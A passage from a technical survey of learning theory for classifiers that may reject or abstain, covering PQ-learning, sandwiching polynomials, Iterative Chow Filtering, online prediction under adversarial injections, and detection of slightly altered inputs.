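Nearly all inputs from P may lie closer to the boundary than that. The learner therefore applies a Forster transform, a linear change of coordinates that spreads the training inputs over all directions. Afterwards, at least a fraction 1/(4n) of the remaining training inputs lie at least 1/(2√n) from the boundary. The learner handles these, sets them aside and repeats the procedure on the rest. After at most 4n·ln(2/ε) rounds, at most a fraction ε/2 of the training inputs remain, and the final classifier rejects any input that no round accepted.

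With high probability, every answer this classifier gives is correct, for all inputs at once, so even an attacker who knows the accepted set can't find a mistake in it. This is much more than PQ-learning requires. Hopkins and colleagues had proved exponential lower bounds for such error-free learning with queries, but they allowed queries only within a ball of limited radius, whereas here the learner may query any point in space.

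That freedom is also the main practical obstacle. A radiologist who labels lung scans, for example, could not label a random Gaussian vector of pixels. Even with such labels, the published constants are large. In ten dimensions, with ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the algorithm makes about ten million queries per round for up to 212 rounds, or up to about two billion in total. The method is better suited to cases where the true rule is itself a program that can evaluate any input but is too slow or expensive to run on every test input.

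### The hardness assumptions after October 2026

All the hardness results in this section are conditional. They show that an efficient PQ-learner would solve another problem that people believe to be hard. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved a widely used assumption of this kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each on three variables. Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) describes it as the claim that the hardest instances take exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that is faster than this on every instance, with a computer-checked proof.

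Some results about DNF formulas are no longer supported. Bshouty (2023), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning Monotone Classes*, recounts that Koch, Strassle and Tan used a randomized version of the hypothesis to rule out certain fast learners for DNF formulas. Their result applied to learners that must return a DNF formula themselves. The argument about conjunctions doesn't depend on their result, because boosting returns a vote among many classifiers, which need not be a DNF formula. PQ-learning depends on whether any efficient method can predict a DNF formula's labels. Servedio explains that hardness results of this kind rest on average-case assumptions, which concern typical random instances instead of the worst ones.

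For DNF formulas, the main such assumption concerns random k-SAT, in which each condition involves k randomly chosen variables. With enough conditions, almost every instance has no solution, and the assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can certify this. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz showed in 2016 that an efficient DNF learner could be used to do so. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) derives a similar conclusion even for learners that may guess part of their computation. The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't contradict the assumption, which rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would prove P = NP, which remains an open question. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow (2026) predicts that the new algorithm will never beat the SAT solvers in practical use.

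Little has changed for parity with noise. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems* gives a new algorithm for certifying that noisy parity equations have no good solution, but it only matches the slow running times known for finding one. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (September 2026) lists as open whether the learning problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts with solutions to open problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 groups of theoretical computer science results among them, none about DNF learning or parity with noise.

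The progress on DNF formulas has come in settings where the learner can make queries. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues, 2025) reduced the exponential factor in the running time from 2^k to about 2^(√k) for formulas with k terms. Its learner can ask for the label of any input, or propose a formula and receive a counterexample if it is wrong. PQ-learning as defined here allows neither kind of query.

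The Exponential Time Hypothesis had stood for about 25 years, so the fact that no one has yet refuted the other assumptions is only moderate evidence for them. But even an efficient DNF learner would not automatically PQ-learn conjunctions, because the known reduction only turns a PQ-learner for conjunctions into a DNF learner. The lower bound of Diakonikolas and colleagues for intersections of two halfspaces doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, but it covers only statistical-query learners.

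## Fast algorithms when the training distribution is known

The hardness results for PQ-learning concern learners that must work for every P. Learning can be much faster if P is a simple distribution fixed in advance, even though Q is arbitrary. The two standard choices for P are the Gaussian distribution and the uniform distribution on the hypercube (the set of bit strings of a given length). Klivans and colleagues conclude from their equivalence theorem that efficient TDS learning, in which the learner accepts or rejects the whole test set, requires some assumption about P even for simple classes.

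From here on, d is the number of coordinates of an input, not the VC dimension. The algorithms below don't need an ERM. Most of them run in time d^{O(ℓ)}, where ℓ is the degree of certain polynomials that approximate the true rule.

### Polynomials above and below the true rule

Suppose inputs have a single coordinate x, P is the standard Gaussian, and the true rule f labels an input 1 exactly when x ≥ 4. Only about one in 30,000 inputs drawn from P has label 1. A training set of 1,000 inputs will therefore probably contain only inputs labeled 0, and the learner will answer 0 everywhere. An adversary can then cause errors by submitting inputs at x = 5.

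The polynomial (x/4)⁴ is never below f, because it is at least 1 wherever x ≥ 4 and never negative elsewhere. The constant 0 is never above f. Since x⁴ averages 3 under the Gaussian, the two polynomials differ by 3/256 on average, or 1.2%. A pair of polynomials is called sandwiching if p_up is at least f on every input, p_down is at most f on every input, and their average gap under P is small. A higher degree can narrow the gap, for example to 0.16% with (x/4)⁸ as the upper polynomial.

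The share of test inputs with label 1 is at most the average of (x/4)⁴ over the test set. If x⁴ averages 3 there too, the learner's answer of 0 is wrong on at most 1.2% of the test inputs, and the learner can compute this bound without any test labels. If the adversary places 10% of the test inputs at x = 5, the average of x⁴ rises to 65, so the learner can detect the attack.

With more coordinates, the rule might be w·x ≥ 4 for some unknown direction w. The upper polynomial (w·x/4)⁴ then depends on w, but its average is a weighted sum of averages of products of four coordinates. A learner that checks the averages of all these products therefore covers every direction. It doesn't need to find the sandwiching polynomials, which appear only in the proof. With 100 coordinates there are about 4.4 million such products, and the number grows rapidly with the degree.

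*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) uses this idea to build TDS learners for many classes. The algorithm compares the average of each product of up to ℓ coordinates on the test set with its average under P, and rejects the test set if any of these differ noticeably. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree ℓ to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign to classify.

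Their proof needs the average squared gap between p_up and p_down to be small because it uses the squared difference to measure how far the fitted polynomial is from a sandwiching polynomial. It uses the squared difference because that is itself a polynomial, unlike the absolute difference, so its average carries over from P to Q when the low-degree averages match. But the average squared gap can be much harder to keep small than the average gap. A gap of 100 on one input in 10,000 adds only 0.01 to the average gap but 1 to the average squared gap.

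### Removing inputs instead of rejecting the batch

Matching averages is sensitive to outliers. If one test input in 1,000 lies at x = 20, the average of x⁴ rises from 3 to about 163 and the learner rejects everything, even though such inputs can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* removes suspicious inputs instead. For several standard classes, this gave the first PQ-learners whose running time is not exponential in a power of d.

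The algorithm works with polynomials p of degree at most k, scaled so that p² averages 1 under P. It has a parameter α between 0 and 1.

1. Find the polynomial p for which p² has the largest average over the accepted test inputs. This amounts to finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix.
2. If that average is at most about 50/α, stop.
3. Otherwise find a threshold τ such that the share of test inputs with p(x)² > τ is at least 10/α times the share of P. Reject all inputs above the threshold and go back to step 1.

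Such a threshold always exists. The average of p² equals the area under the curve that gives, for each τ, the share of inputs with p² > τ. If the test curve stayed below 10/α times the curve for P at every τ, the test average would be at most 10/α times the average under P, so it could not be so large.

Every rejected region therefore contains far less of P than of the test set. The paper proves that rej_P is at most α·TV(P, Q) + ε/2, so the learner rejects few ordinary inputs when the shift is small. A similar bound holds when an adversary composes the test set. If the adversary replaces 10% of a sufficiently large batch and α is 0.1, the honest inputs that the learner wrongly rejects make up at most 1% of the batch, plus ε/2.

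The same filter gives a tolerant TDS learner, which must accept whenever the distance between P and Q is at most some θ, not only when they are equal. With θ = 5%, it must accept the earlier batch of hospital scans in which 5% came from a new machine. If some rule in the class fits all labels, the learner's error is at most 2θ + ε, or slightly over 10% in this example.

For halfspaces under a Gaussian P, the PQ-learner runs in time d^(O(log(1/ε))). If both labels are reasonably common, the learner can locate the boundary precisely from the training data, and it rejects only the thin region where slightly different boundaries would give different labels. If nearly all training labels are the same, it predicts that label everywhere and uses the filter to remove test inputs that lie too far out, such as those at x = 5.

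For other classes, the method needs polynomials with a small squared gap, which can require a lot of computation. For DNF formulas of size s, the best known such polynomials have degree about √s, whereas a degree that grows only as a power of log s is enough to make the plain gap small.

### Iterative Chow Filtering

*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) showed that a small plain gap is enough for TDS learning. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2026) listed the same question for PQ-learning as open. Three months later, in May 2026, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that a small plain gap is enough for PQ-learning too.

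Their idea is to look at the trained classifier h as well as the inputs. Where h answers 0, it errs exactly when f is 1, and f is at most p_up. Where h answers 1, it errs exactly when 1 − f is 1, and 1 − f is at most 1 − p_down. The error rate on accepted test inputs is therefore at most the average, over the test set, of

(1 − h)·p_up + h·(1 − p_down),

with rejected inputs counted as zero. This expression contains no squares, so the plain gap is enough. It consists of averages of polynomials taken separately over the inputs that h labels 0 and those it labels 1. Such averages are known as Chow parameters, after the same Chow who studied the reject option in 1957.

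The TDS learner requires these averages to be nearly equal under P and Q. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show with a simple example that a PQ-learner can't require this. Let P be uniform between −1 and 1, let Q be uniform between 0 and 1, and let h answer 1 when x ≥ 0. A learner that rejects little of P must accept almost everything between 0 and 1. The average of h is then about 1 over the accepted test inputs, but 1/2 under P. Such a learner can't make the two averages match, even though the test inputs are ordinary and only twice as frequent as in training.

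Their algorithm therefore allows the averages to differ by a factor R. For nonnegative polynomials, the average over accepted test inputs may be up to R times the average under P. In the example, R = 2 is enough. If f fits all the labels and this condition holds, the error rate on Q is at most about

R·(training error of h + 2 × average gap).

With R = 10, a training error of 0.05% and an average gap of 0.01%, the bound is 0.7%.

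The algorithm enforces the condition as follows.

1. Fit a polynomial of degree ℓ to the training labels, minimizing the average absolute error, and turn it into a classifier h with outputs 0 and 1.
2. Reject the few inputs on which polynomials that are moderate under P take extreme values.
3. Among the inputs that h labels 1, and separately among those it labels 0, look for a polynomial whose average over the accepted test inputs is more than R times its average absolute value under P. This is a convex optimization problem.
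4. If no polynomial violates the condition by more than a small tolerance, stop.
5. Otherwise find a cutoff that the polynomial exceeds, in absolute value, on a share of the test inputs at least R times as large as the share of training inputs. Reject everything beyond the cutoff that has the same label under h, and go back to step 3.

In the Gaussian example, h answers 0 everywhere and the adversary has placed 10% of the test inputs at x = 5. With R = 10, the polynomial x⁴ violates the condition because it averages 65 on the test set and 3 under P. The lowest cutoff that satisfies step 5 corresponds to |x| of about 2.54. About 11% of the test inputs lie beyond it, compared with 1.1% of P. Rejecting this region removes all of the adversary's inputs and about 1% of those drawn from P.

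The ratio in step 5 also limits how much of P is removed in total. In each round, the fraction of P removed is at most 1/R times the fraction of the test set removed, and no test input can be removed twice. The total removed from P is therefore at most 1/R, plus a small amount from step 2 and from sampling error. With R = 10 this is about 10%, however much Q differs from P. A second bound, (TV(P, Q) + ε)/(R − 1), is better for small shifts. With R = 10 and a total variation distance of 5%, it gives about 0.6% plus the small term ε/9. A permitted rejection rate of ρ corresponds to R = 1/ρ, which is also the factor in the earlier error bound for noisy labels.

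The method also improves tolerant TDS learning. If R = 10 and some rule fits all labels, a learner that must accept any shift of up to 5% has an error of at most 5.6% + ε, instead of 10% + ε.

### Running times

The table gives Chandrasekaran and colleagues' comparison with the best earlier PQ-learners. The error and rejection rates are constant, and a single rule in the class labels both training and test inputs. A polynomial threshold function labels an input by the sign of a polynomial, so halfspaces are the degree-1 case. Log-concave distributions include Gaussians and uniform distributions on convex bodies.

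| Concept class | Training distribution | Iterative Chow Filtering | Best earlier time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial threshold functions of degree 2 | Uniform on the hypercube | Polynomial in d | 2^(O(d)) |
| Polynomial threshold functions of constant degree | Gaussian | Polynomial in d | 2^(poly(d)) |
| Functions of a constant number of halfspaces | Log-concave, standardized | Polynomial in d | None |
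| DNF formulas of size s | Uniform on the hypercube | d^(O(log² s)) | d^(Õ(√s)) |
| Circuits of size s and depth t | Uniform on the hypercube | d^((log s)^(O(t))) | d^(√s·(log s)^(O(t))), for formulas only |

For DNF formulas, the new running time roughly matches what Linial, Mansour and Nisan achieved in 1993 for ordinary learning under the uniform distribution, so allowing arbitrary test inputs adds little to the known running time. If s is proportional to d, the exponent now grows as log² d, down from roughly √d.

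These results are still theoretical. Even ignoring the unknown constant, log² s is about 100 for s = 1,000 with logarithms to base 2, and an algorithm that takes d^100 steps is impractical. A running time that is polynomial in d can also have an enormous exponent. For threshold functions of degree 2 on the hypercube, the required degree ℓ is of order 1/(ερ)⁹, up to logarithmic factors. With ε and ρ both at 10%, that is 10^18. An operator could run the filter with polynomials of degree 2 or 3, but the theorem would then usually give no useful error bound.

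Sandwiching polynomials of lower degree would reduce these exponents. For arbitrary functions of k halfspaces under a Gaussian, the 2026 paper by Klivans and colleagues reduces the degree from exponential in k to about k⁵ at constant accuracy. Their construction replaces the rule's sharp boundary with a gradual slope, slightly outside the boundary for p_up and slightly inside it for p_down, and then approximates the slopes by polynomials. The squared gap between p_up and p_down also stays small, so the 2024 algorithm can use these polynomials too.

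For some classes, learning takes longer when Q is arbitrary, even if P is known. A rule on d-bit strings is monotone if changing a 0 to a 1 never changes the label from 1 to 0. Ordinary learners for monotone rules under the uniform distribution take time exponential in about √d. Klivans and colleagues proved in 2023 that TDS learners need time exponential in d. The same is true of PQ-learners, since any PQ-learner can serve as a TDS learner.

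### What the assumption costs

Iterative Chow Filtering uses only a sample from P, not a formula for it. Its proof assumes that the class has low-degree sandwiching polynomials under P and that P is hypercontractive. Hypercontractivity roughly means that no low-degree polynomial gets most of its size from very rare, very large values. All log-concave distributions are hypercontractive, and so are strings of independent bits, even biased ones.

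An operator can partly check the first assumption. The gap between p_up and p_down is a polynomial, so if the low-degree averages of the training inputs match those of a Gaussian closely enough, the gap on the training inputs is nearly as small as under the Gaussian. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) uses this fact for learning without distribution shift. If its tester finds that the averages match, the learner's guarantee holds even if the inputs are not Gaussian. Klivans and colleagues note that such tests could replace the assumption about P in TDS learning. Hypercontractivity is harder to check because it depends on extreme values that a sample may not contain.

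Most real data would probably fail such a test. The pixels of a lung scan are not independent bits, and nothing guarantees that they follow a log-concave distribution. The assumption is easiest to satisfy when the operator generates the training inputs, for example by running a slow program on random bit strings and recording its outputs. But rej_P then measures how often the classifier rejects random strings, which may be a poor estimate of how often it rejects real users' inputs.

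If P does not satisfy the assumptions and nobody checks, the rejection bound is safer than the error bound. It comes mainly from comparing the test inputs with the actual training sample, and the operator can measure rej_P on further inputs from P. The error bound depends on the gap. In the example with R = 10, it rises from 0.7% to 20.5% if the average gap is 1% instead of 0.01%. A few outliers can have a large effect. If one training input in 1,000 lies at x = −20, the average of (x/4)⁴ rises from 1.2% to about 64%, and that polynomial is no longer useful as a certificate. The algorithm would still stop normally and return a classifier, with no sign that the bound had failed.

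Checking averages also can't reveal whether the class contains a good rule. Suppose P is uniform over bit strings with an even number of 1s, Q is uniform over those with an odd number, and the true rule labels even strings 0 and odd strings 1. All training labels are 0, so h outputs 0 everywhere. Under both P and Q, any d − 1 of the bits look like independent coin flips, so every average of degree below d is the same under P, Q and the uniform distribution. The filter therefore accepts the whole test set, and h is wrong on all of it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because no small DNF formula does well on both distributions, so the bound for that class allows an error rate of nearly 100%.

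## Abstaining when inputs arrive one at a time

Rejectron and Min-Max Abstention need a batch of unlabelled test inputs before they can decide which to reject. A self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar road sign has no such batch. In the online setting, inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner must answer or abstain on each before it sees the next. It usually learns the true label afterwards, and it uses these labels in place of the unlabelled test set. In this section, T is the number of rounds and d is again the VC dimension.

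### Learners that may say "I don't know"

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) studied an online learner that may abstain but must not give wrong answers. An adversary picks the true rule from a class H and also picks every input. The learner sees a label only after it abstains, and the aim is to limit the number of abstentions. They designed the model for agents that explore. An agent that guesses the travel times of roads it has never taken may settle permanently on a slow route. If it can tell which travel times it doesn't know, it has a reason to try those roads.

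If H is finite, the learner can use Rivest and Sloan's method of answering only when all rules that fit the labels so far agree. Every abstention then eliminates at least one rule, so there are at most |H| − 1 abstentions. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a bar has one patron who starts fights and another who prevents them, and the owner tries to predict each evening whether a fight will break out. With 20 patrons there are 380 ways to assign the two roles, so the owner abstains on at most 379 evenings.

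For some classes the learner can't do better. Suppose each rule labels the integers from 0 to a as 1 and larger ones as 0, where a can be any integer from 0 to 999,999. If the true a is 0, an adversary can submit 999,999, then 999,998, and so on down to 1. Each label eliminates only one rule, so the learner abstains 999,999 times.

Allowing a few mistakes can greatly reduce the number of abstentions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, prove that a learner that may make k mistakes needs at most (k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions, where |H| is the number of candidate rules. Suppose there are a million rules and one permitted mistake. Until it makes that mistake, the learner follows the majority of the remaining rules if fewer than 1,000 disagree with the majority, and abstains otherwise. Each of these abstentions eliminates at least 1,000 rules,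 so there are at most 1,000 of them. The mistake leaves fewer than 1,000 rules, and the learner then abstains whenever they disagree, which happens at most 1,000 times. Permitting two mistakes reduces the total from 2,000 abstentions to 300. A learner that always follows the majority never abstains and makes at most 19 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half the remaining rules.

All these bounds grow with the number of rules. If a can be any real number, there are infinitely many rules, so the bounds give no guarantee.

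### Littlestone dimension

Counting the rules in a class is too crude for some infinite classes. The Littlestone dimension better measures how hard a class is when an adversary picks every input. It is defined using binary trees with an input at each branching point, where one branch stands for the label 0 and the other for the label 1. The dimension is the depth of the deepest full tree in which every path from top to bottom agrees with some rule in the class. It determines, up to a constant factor, how many mistakes an adversary can force on a learner that always has to answer. The next input in the tree can depend on the earlier labels, whereas the VC dimension uses a fixed set of points.

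This difference matters even for thresholds, whose VC dimension is 1. If the threshold θ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the tree can start with the input 0.5. If its label is 1, the next input is 0.25, and if its label is 0, the next is 0.75. Each label leaves an interval of possible thresholds, so the tree can continue forever and the Littlestone dimension is infinite. An adversary who must fix θ in advance can choose it at random and always submit the midpoint of the remaining interval. Any learner that always answers is then wrong about half the time.

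### Ordinary inputs mixed with injected ones

In practice, most streams contain many ordinary inputs. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model that takes advantage of this. An adversary first fixes P and the true rule f. Each round then has four steps.

1. The adversary decides whether to inject an input of its choice. If it doesn't, nature draws an ordinary input from P.
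2. The learner sees the input, but not where it came from.
3. The learner answers 0 or 1, or abstains.
4. The learner sees the correct label, f(x).

The adversary may inject any number of inputs and react to everything that has happened so far, but it can't falsify labels. Mistakes count in every round, while abstentions count only on ordinary inputs. Ignoring abstentions on injected inputs is reasonable only if forcing an abstention does no harm. The total mistakes and total counted abstentions correspond to err_Q and rej_P in PQ-learning.

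For thresholds, a learner can simply abstain whenever the label is uncertain. Here is a short run with the true threshold at 6.

| Round | Input | Source (hidden) | Uncertain region | Answer | Label | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Ordinary | Everywhere | Abstain | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | Ordinary | Above 2 | Abstain | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5.5 | Injected | 2 to 9 | Abstain | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | Ordinary | 5.5 to 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
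| 5 | 7 | Injected | 5.5 to 9 | Abstain | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 6.2 | Injected | 5.5 to 7 | Abstain | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 8 | Ordinary | 5.5 to 6.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 5.8 | Ordinary | 5.5 to 6.2 | Abstain | 0 | 1 |

The learner makes no mistakes, and three abstentions count against it. The injected inputs even help it, because their labels are correct. Without the input at 5.5, it would have had to abstain in round 4.

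Goel and colleagues prove that this learner's expected number of charged abstentions over T rounds is at most about 2·log T. Injected inputs can only shrink the uncertain region, so the symmetry argument from the batch setting still applies, and the n-th ordinary input falls into the region with probability at most 2/n. These probabilities add up to about 19 over 10,000 rounds, however many inputs the adversary injects.

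### Learning from mistakes

The same strategy fails for intervals because a learner that has seen only negative inputs would abstain in every gap between them. The batch learner could count the test inputs in each gap, but an online learner can instead answer 0 whenever an input lies between two neighbouring negative inputs. If this is wrong, the learner finds out from the label that the input is in the interval, and afterwards only the interval's two ends are uncertain. The learner makes a single mistake, and its charged abstentions again grow only as log T. Repeating the misclassified input does not cause another mistake because the learner now knows its label.

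Goel and colleagues extend this idea to every class of finite VC dimension by measuring how much the learner would learn from a mistake. Let V be the current version space, and let ρ_k(V) be the probability that the rules in V can label k fresh draws from P in every possible way. For k = 1, this is the probability that rules in V disagree on the label of a fresh draw from P.

Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 1, the class is intervals, and 99 negative inputs have divided the line into 100 equal gaps. Two fresh draws can have all four labellings only if they fall into the same gap, so ρ_2 is 1%. An input then arrives in the middle of a gap. If its label is 0, ρ_2 falls slightly, to 0.995%. If its label is 1, the true interval contains this point, and two draws can have all four labellings only if they fall in this gap on opposite sides of the point, so ρ_2 falls to 0.005%. The learner answers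 0, because a mistake would eliminate nearly all the uncertainty.

In general, the learner starts with k = d and computes what ρ_k would become under each possible label of the new input. If both values are at least 60% of the current ρ_k, it abstains. Otherwise it answers with the label that gives the larger value, so every mistake reduces ρ_k by at least 40%. When ρ_k falls to T^(−k), the learner continues with k − 1. Once ρ_1 is at most 1/T, it abstains on every uncertain input.

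The learner rarely abstains on ordinary inputs. If ρ_k would remain high under both labels, the new input and k fresh draws must often form a set of k + 1 points that V can label in every way. Averaged over ordinary inputs, the probability of this is ρ_{k+1}, so the learner abstains on an ordinary input with probability at most 5·ρ_{k+1}/ρ_k. When the learner uses ρ_k, ρ_{k+1} is small enough that this bound is at most 5/T. Goel and colleagues bound the expected number of mistakes by d²·log T and the expected number of charged abstentions by 6d. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) later corrected some inaccuracies in their proofs.

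*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, November 2026) proved the conjecture that the number of mistakes should grow with d rather than d². The original learner's mistakes are bounded separately for each k, and these bounds add up to order d². The new learner combines all the ρ_k into a single weighted sum and abstains if both labels would leave more than three quarters of it. For d = 10 and a million rounds, it makes at most 480 mistakes in any run and at most two charged abstentions on average.

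These bounds are far better than those for PQ-learning, but the learner has to know P exactly. Edelman and Goel (2026) point out in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that estimating the required probabilities directly would take T^(O(d)) samples.

### When the learner does not know P

A learner that doesn't know P can estimate ρ_1 only from past inputs, which include injected ones. One natural estimate is the fraction of past inputs whose labels would each be uncertain if the learner had seen only the others. An adversary can push this fraction almost to zero, without any change in P, by submitting a million copies of an old input, because the label of each copy follows from the others.

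Goel and colleagues found ways around this for some classes. For axis-aligned rectangles in p dimensions, the learner keeps the smallest box that contains all positive inputs so far. When an uncertain input arrives outside the box, the learner counts the earlier inputs with a coordinate that lies between the box and the new input. It answers 0 if there are at least α of them and abstains otherwise. After a mistake, the box grows past all those coordinates. Each earlier input can count toward at most p mistakes, once per coordinate, so the learner makes at most pT/α mistakes. Copies of an old input can't cause extra abstentions, because they leave the box unchanged and can only add to the count. A new positive input can enlarge the box and so lower the count, but the box never grows beyond the true rectangle, which limits how many ordinary inputs the adversary can affect. With the best α,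 both mistakes and charged abstentions are of order √(pT·log T). For classes of VC dimension 1, Goel and colleagues prove a similar bound of order √(T·log T).

Edelman and Goel showed that some loss of order √T is unavoidable. For T = 10,000, their example uses a tree in which every node has 100 children. Each rule assigns label 1 to the nodes on one path down from the root and 0 to all others, which gives a class of VC dimension 1. The stream consists of 100 blocks of 100 rounds. In each block, the inputs are random children of one node on the true path, and exactly one of that node's children is also on the path. One randomly chosen block contains the ordinary inputs, and the adversary injects the other 99 blocks.

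Suppose a child appears for the first time, and the positive child of its block had not appeared before. If the learner answers 0, it is wrong with probability at least 1/100. If it abstains, the expected penalty is also 1/100, because one block in 100 is ordinary. The total penalty is therefore of order 100, or √T, whatever the learner does. A learner given P could identify the ordinary block and abstain without penalty in the other 99.

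*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee that covers every class of finite VC dimension when P is unknown. The method runs many learners at once and combines their answers. Each learner assumes that a different set of past inputs is ordinary, and at least one of these assumptions is correct. The method can keep both mistakes and charged abstentions to order T^(3/4), up to factors of d and log T.

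Blanchard and colleagues reduced their combined number to order √(dT), and proved that for some classes no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. Their learner looks for sets of past inputs whose labels could all change freely while every other label stays the same. Each such set of k inputs adds β^k to a score, for a small number β. Because the score is a sum rather than a fraction, copies of old inputs can't dilute it. The learner abstains if either label for the new input would leave the score above three quarters of its current value, and otherwise answers with the label that gives the higher score.

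Each new input multiplies the score by at most 1 + β, each mistake removes at least a quarter of the score, and the score never falls below 1, so the learner makes at most about 3.5·βT mistakes. The bound on abstentions uses the fact that any sequence contains only about 2d/β inputs on which the learner would have abstained if that input had come last. Since the ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the i-th one is among these with probability at most about 2d/(βi).

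With d = 10, a million rounds and β = √(d/T), these formulas limit mistakes to 1.1% of rounds and charged abstentions to 3.9%. The PQ bound for a million inputs of each kind was 6.8% errors and 3.4% rejections. The trade-off is the same as in the batch setting. A learner that makes T^α mistakes may need about d·T^(1−α) charged abstentions, so the product of the two rates is about d/T.

This guarantee applies only to oblivious adversaries, who fix all injected inputs before the stream starts. If injections depend on earlier ordinary inputs, reordering the ordinary inputs would change the injections too, and the argument about random order fails. Real attackers can usually react to what they see. It remains open whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against such attackers when P is unknown. Goel and colleagues' learners for rectangles and VC dimension 1 withstand them. Edelman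 and Goel's learner for halfspaces in the plane does too, with a combined error of order T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors. For halfspaces in p dimensions, Blanchard and colleagues prove bounds that contain the factor p⁵·log⁵ T. With p = 2 and T = 1 million, this factor alone is about 16 million, which exceeds T, so the bound is vacuous.

### Noisy labels and running time

All of these learners rely on every label being correct. If the label in round 3 of the threshold run had mistakenly been 1, the learner would have concluded that the threshold was at most 5.5 and answered 1 on every input from 5.5 up to the true threshold of 6.

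Heinzler gave the first theoretical analysis of injected inputs with noisy labels. The thesis covers thresholds whose labels are wrong at random, and bounds both mistakes and the abstentions that count against the learner. Because any single label may be wrong, the main difficulty is deciding when there is enough evidence to update. The learner can abstain while it collects that evidence. In Li and colleagues' model, a learner that has to predict a biased coin's probability of heads to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, can abstain for 738 tosses and then predict the fraction that came up heads. Goel and colleagues list noise as an open problem for their general method.

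Running time is a more immediate obstacle. The learners for thresholds and rectangles are fast, but the general ones have to examine sets of up to d inputs. With d = 10 and a million past inputs, there are about 3 × 10^53 sets of size ten. Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether an efficient learner exists, for example one that calls an ERM as Rejectron does. Goel and colleagues leave the same question open for halfspaces, even when P is Gaussian.

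Efficient methods exist for some classes in the older model, where the adversary picks every input. Sayedi and colleagues give an example in which an input has label 1 if it contains at least one of an unknown set of relevant features. If exactly one of the input's features is undecided and the others are known to be irrelevant, the learner abstains, and the label then shows whether that feature is relevant. If two or more are undecided, the learner answers 1, and a mistake shows that all the input's features are irrelevant. Each abstention settles one feature and each mistake settles at least two, so with n possible features, a learner that makes M mistakes abstains at most n − 2M times.

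### What the labels cost

A PQ-learner needs labels only for its training data, but an online learner also needs them for the inputs it is tested on. Sometimes these labels are available without extra work. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of speculative execution, where a processor predicts which branch a program will take and starts on it before the condition has been evaluated. The program later evaluates the condition anyway, which reveals the label. In medical diagnosis, however, confirming every answer could require a further test for each patient, which would remove much of the benefit of an automatic system. The method can't be used on the private messages in the first section, because nobody may read them to provide the labels.

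Some learners do not need every label. The threshold learner needs labels only after it abstains, because it answers only when it already knows the label. This suits a system that passes rejected inputs to a person, who supplies the label. The learners that use ρ_k can do without labels after abstentions, but they must find out when they have made a mistake. Blanchard and colleagues also give a version of their learner for unknown P that works without labels after abstentions, with similar guarantees. A system in which people review only the rejected inputs would not give these learners the feedback they need.

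The two settings also differ in what an operator can measure. An online operator gets a label for every answer and can count mistakes directly, whereas a batch operator needs extra labels to measure err_Q. But Heinzler notes that the online setting never reveals how many of the learner's abstentions were on ordinary inputs. A batch operator can estimate rej_P from a clean sample of P set aside in advance. Many online services could collect such a sample before they launch. Edelman and Goel leave open how large it would have to be to give a learner most of the advantage of knowing P.

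## Whether rejecting a slightly altered input is easier than classifying it

The adversaries so far could submit any input. Much of the research on attacks against classifiers assumes a weaker adversary, who starts from an honest input and may alter it only slightly, for example by changing an image in ways a person would not notice. The perturbation radius, written ε in this section, is the largest distance the adversary may move the input. Two distances are common for images. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single colour value, so with ε = 8/255 the adversary can shift every value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance between two images, each treated as a list of numbers.

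Small alterations don't change the correct label, so even a classifier that always answers has a chance of succeeding. It has to classify every input within ε of an unaltered input correctly. Its robust error is the share of unaltered inputs for which some alteration within ε produces a wrong answer. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked examples, lowers this error but leaves it high. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best classifiers of 2021 correctly classified about 79% of images under alterations within an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255.

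Many researchers therefore tried to detect altered images and reject them, which looked easier than classifying them correctly. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that if computing time doesn't matter, a classifier that correctly classifies or rejects every image altered within some radius can be converted into one that never rejects and classifies correctly within half that radius.

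### Robust error with a reject option

This literature uses the word detector for a selective classifier that faces altered inputs. Let x be an honest input with label y. The detector succeeds on x at radius ε if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts x itself and labels it y.
- For every x̂ within distance ε of x, it either rejects x̂ or labels it y.

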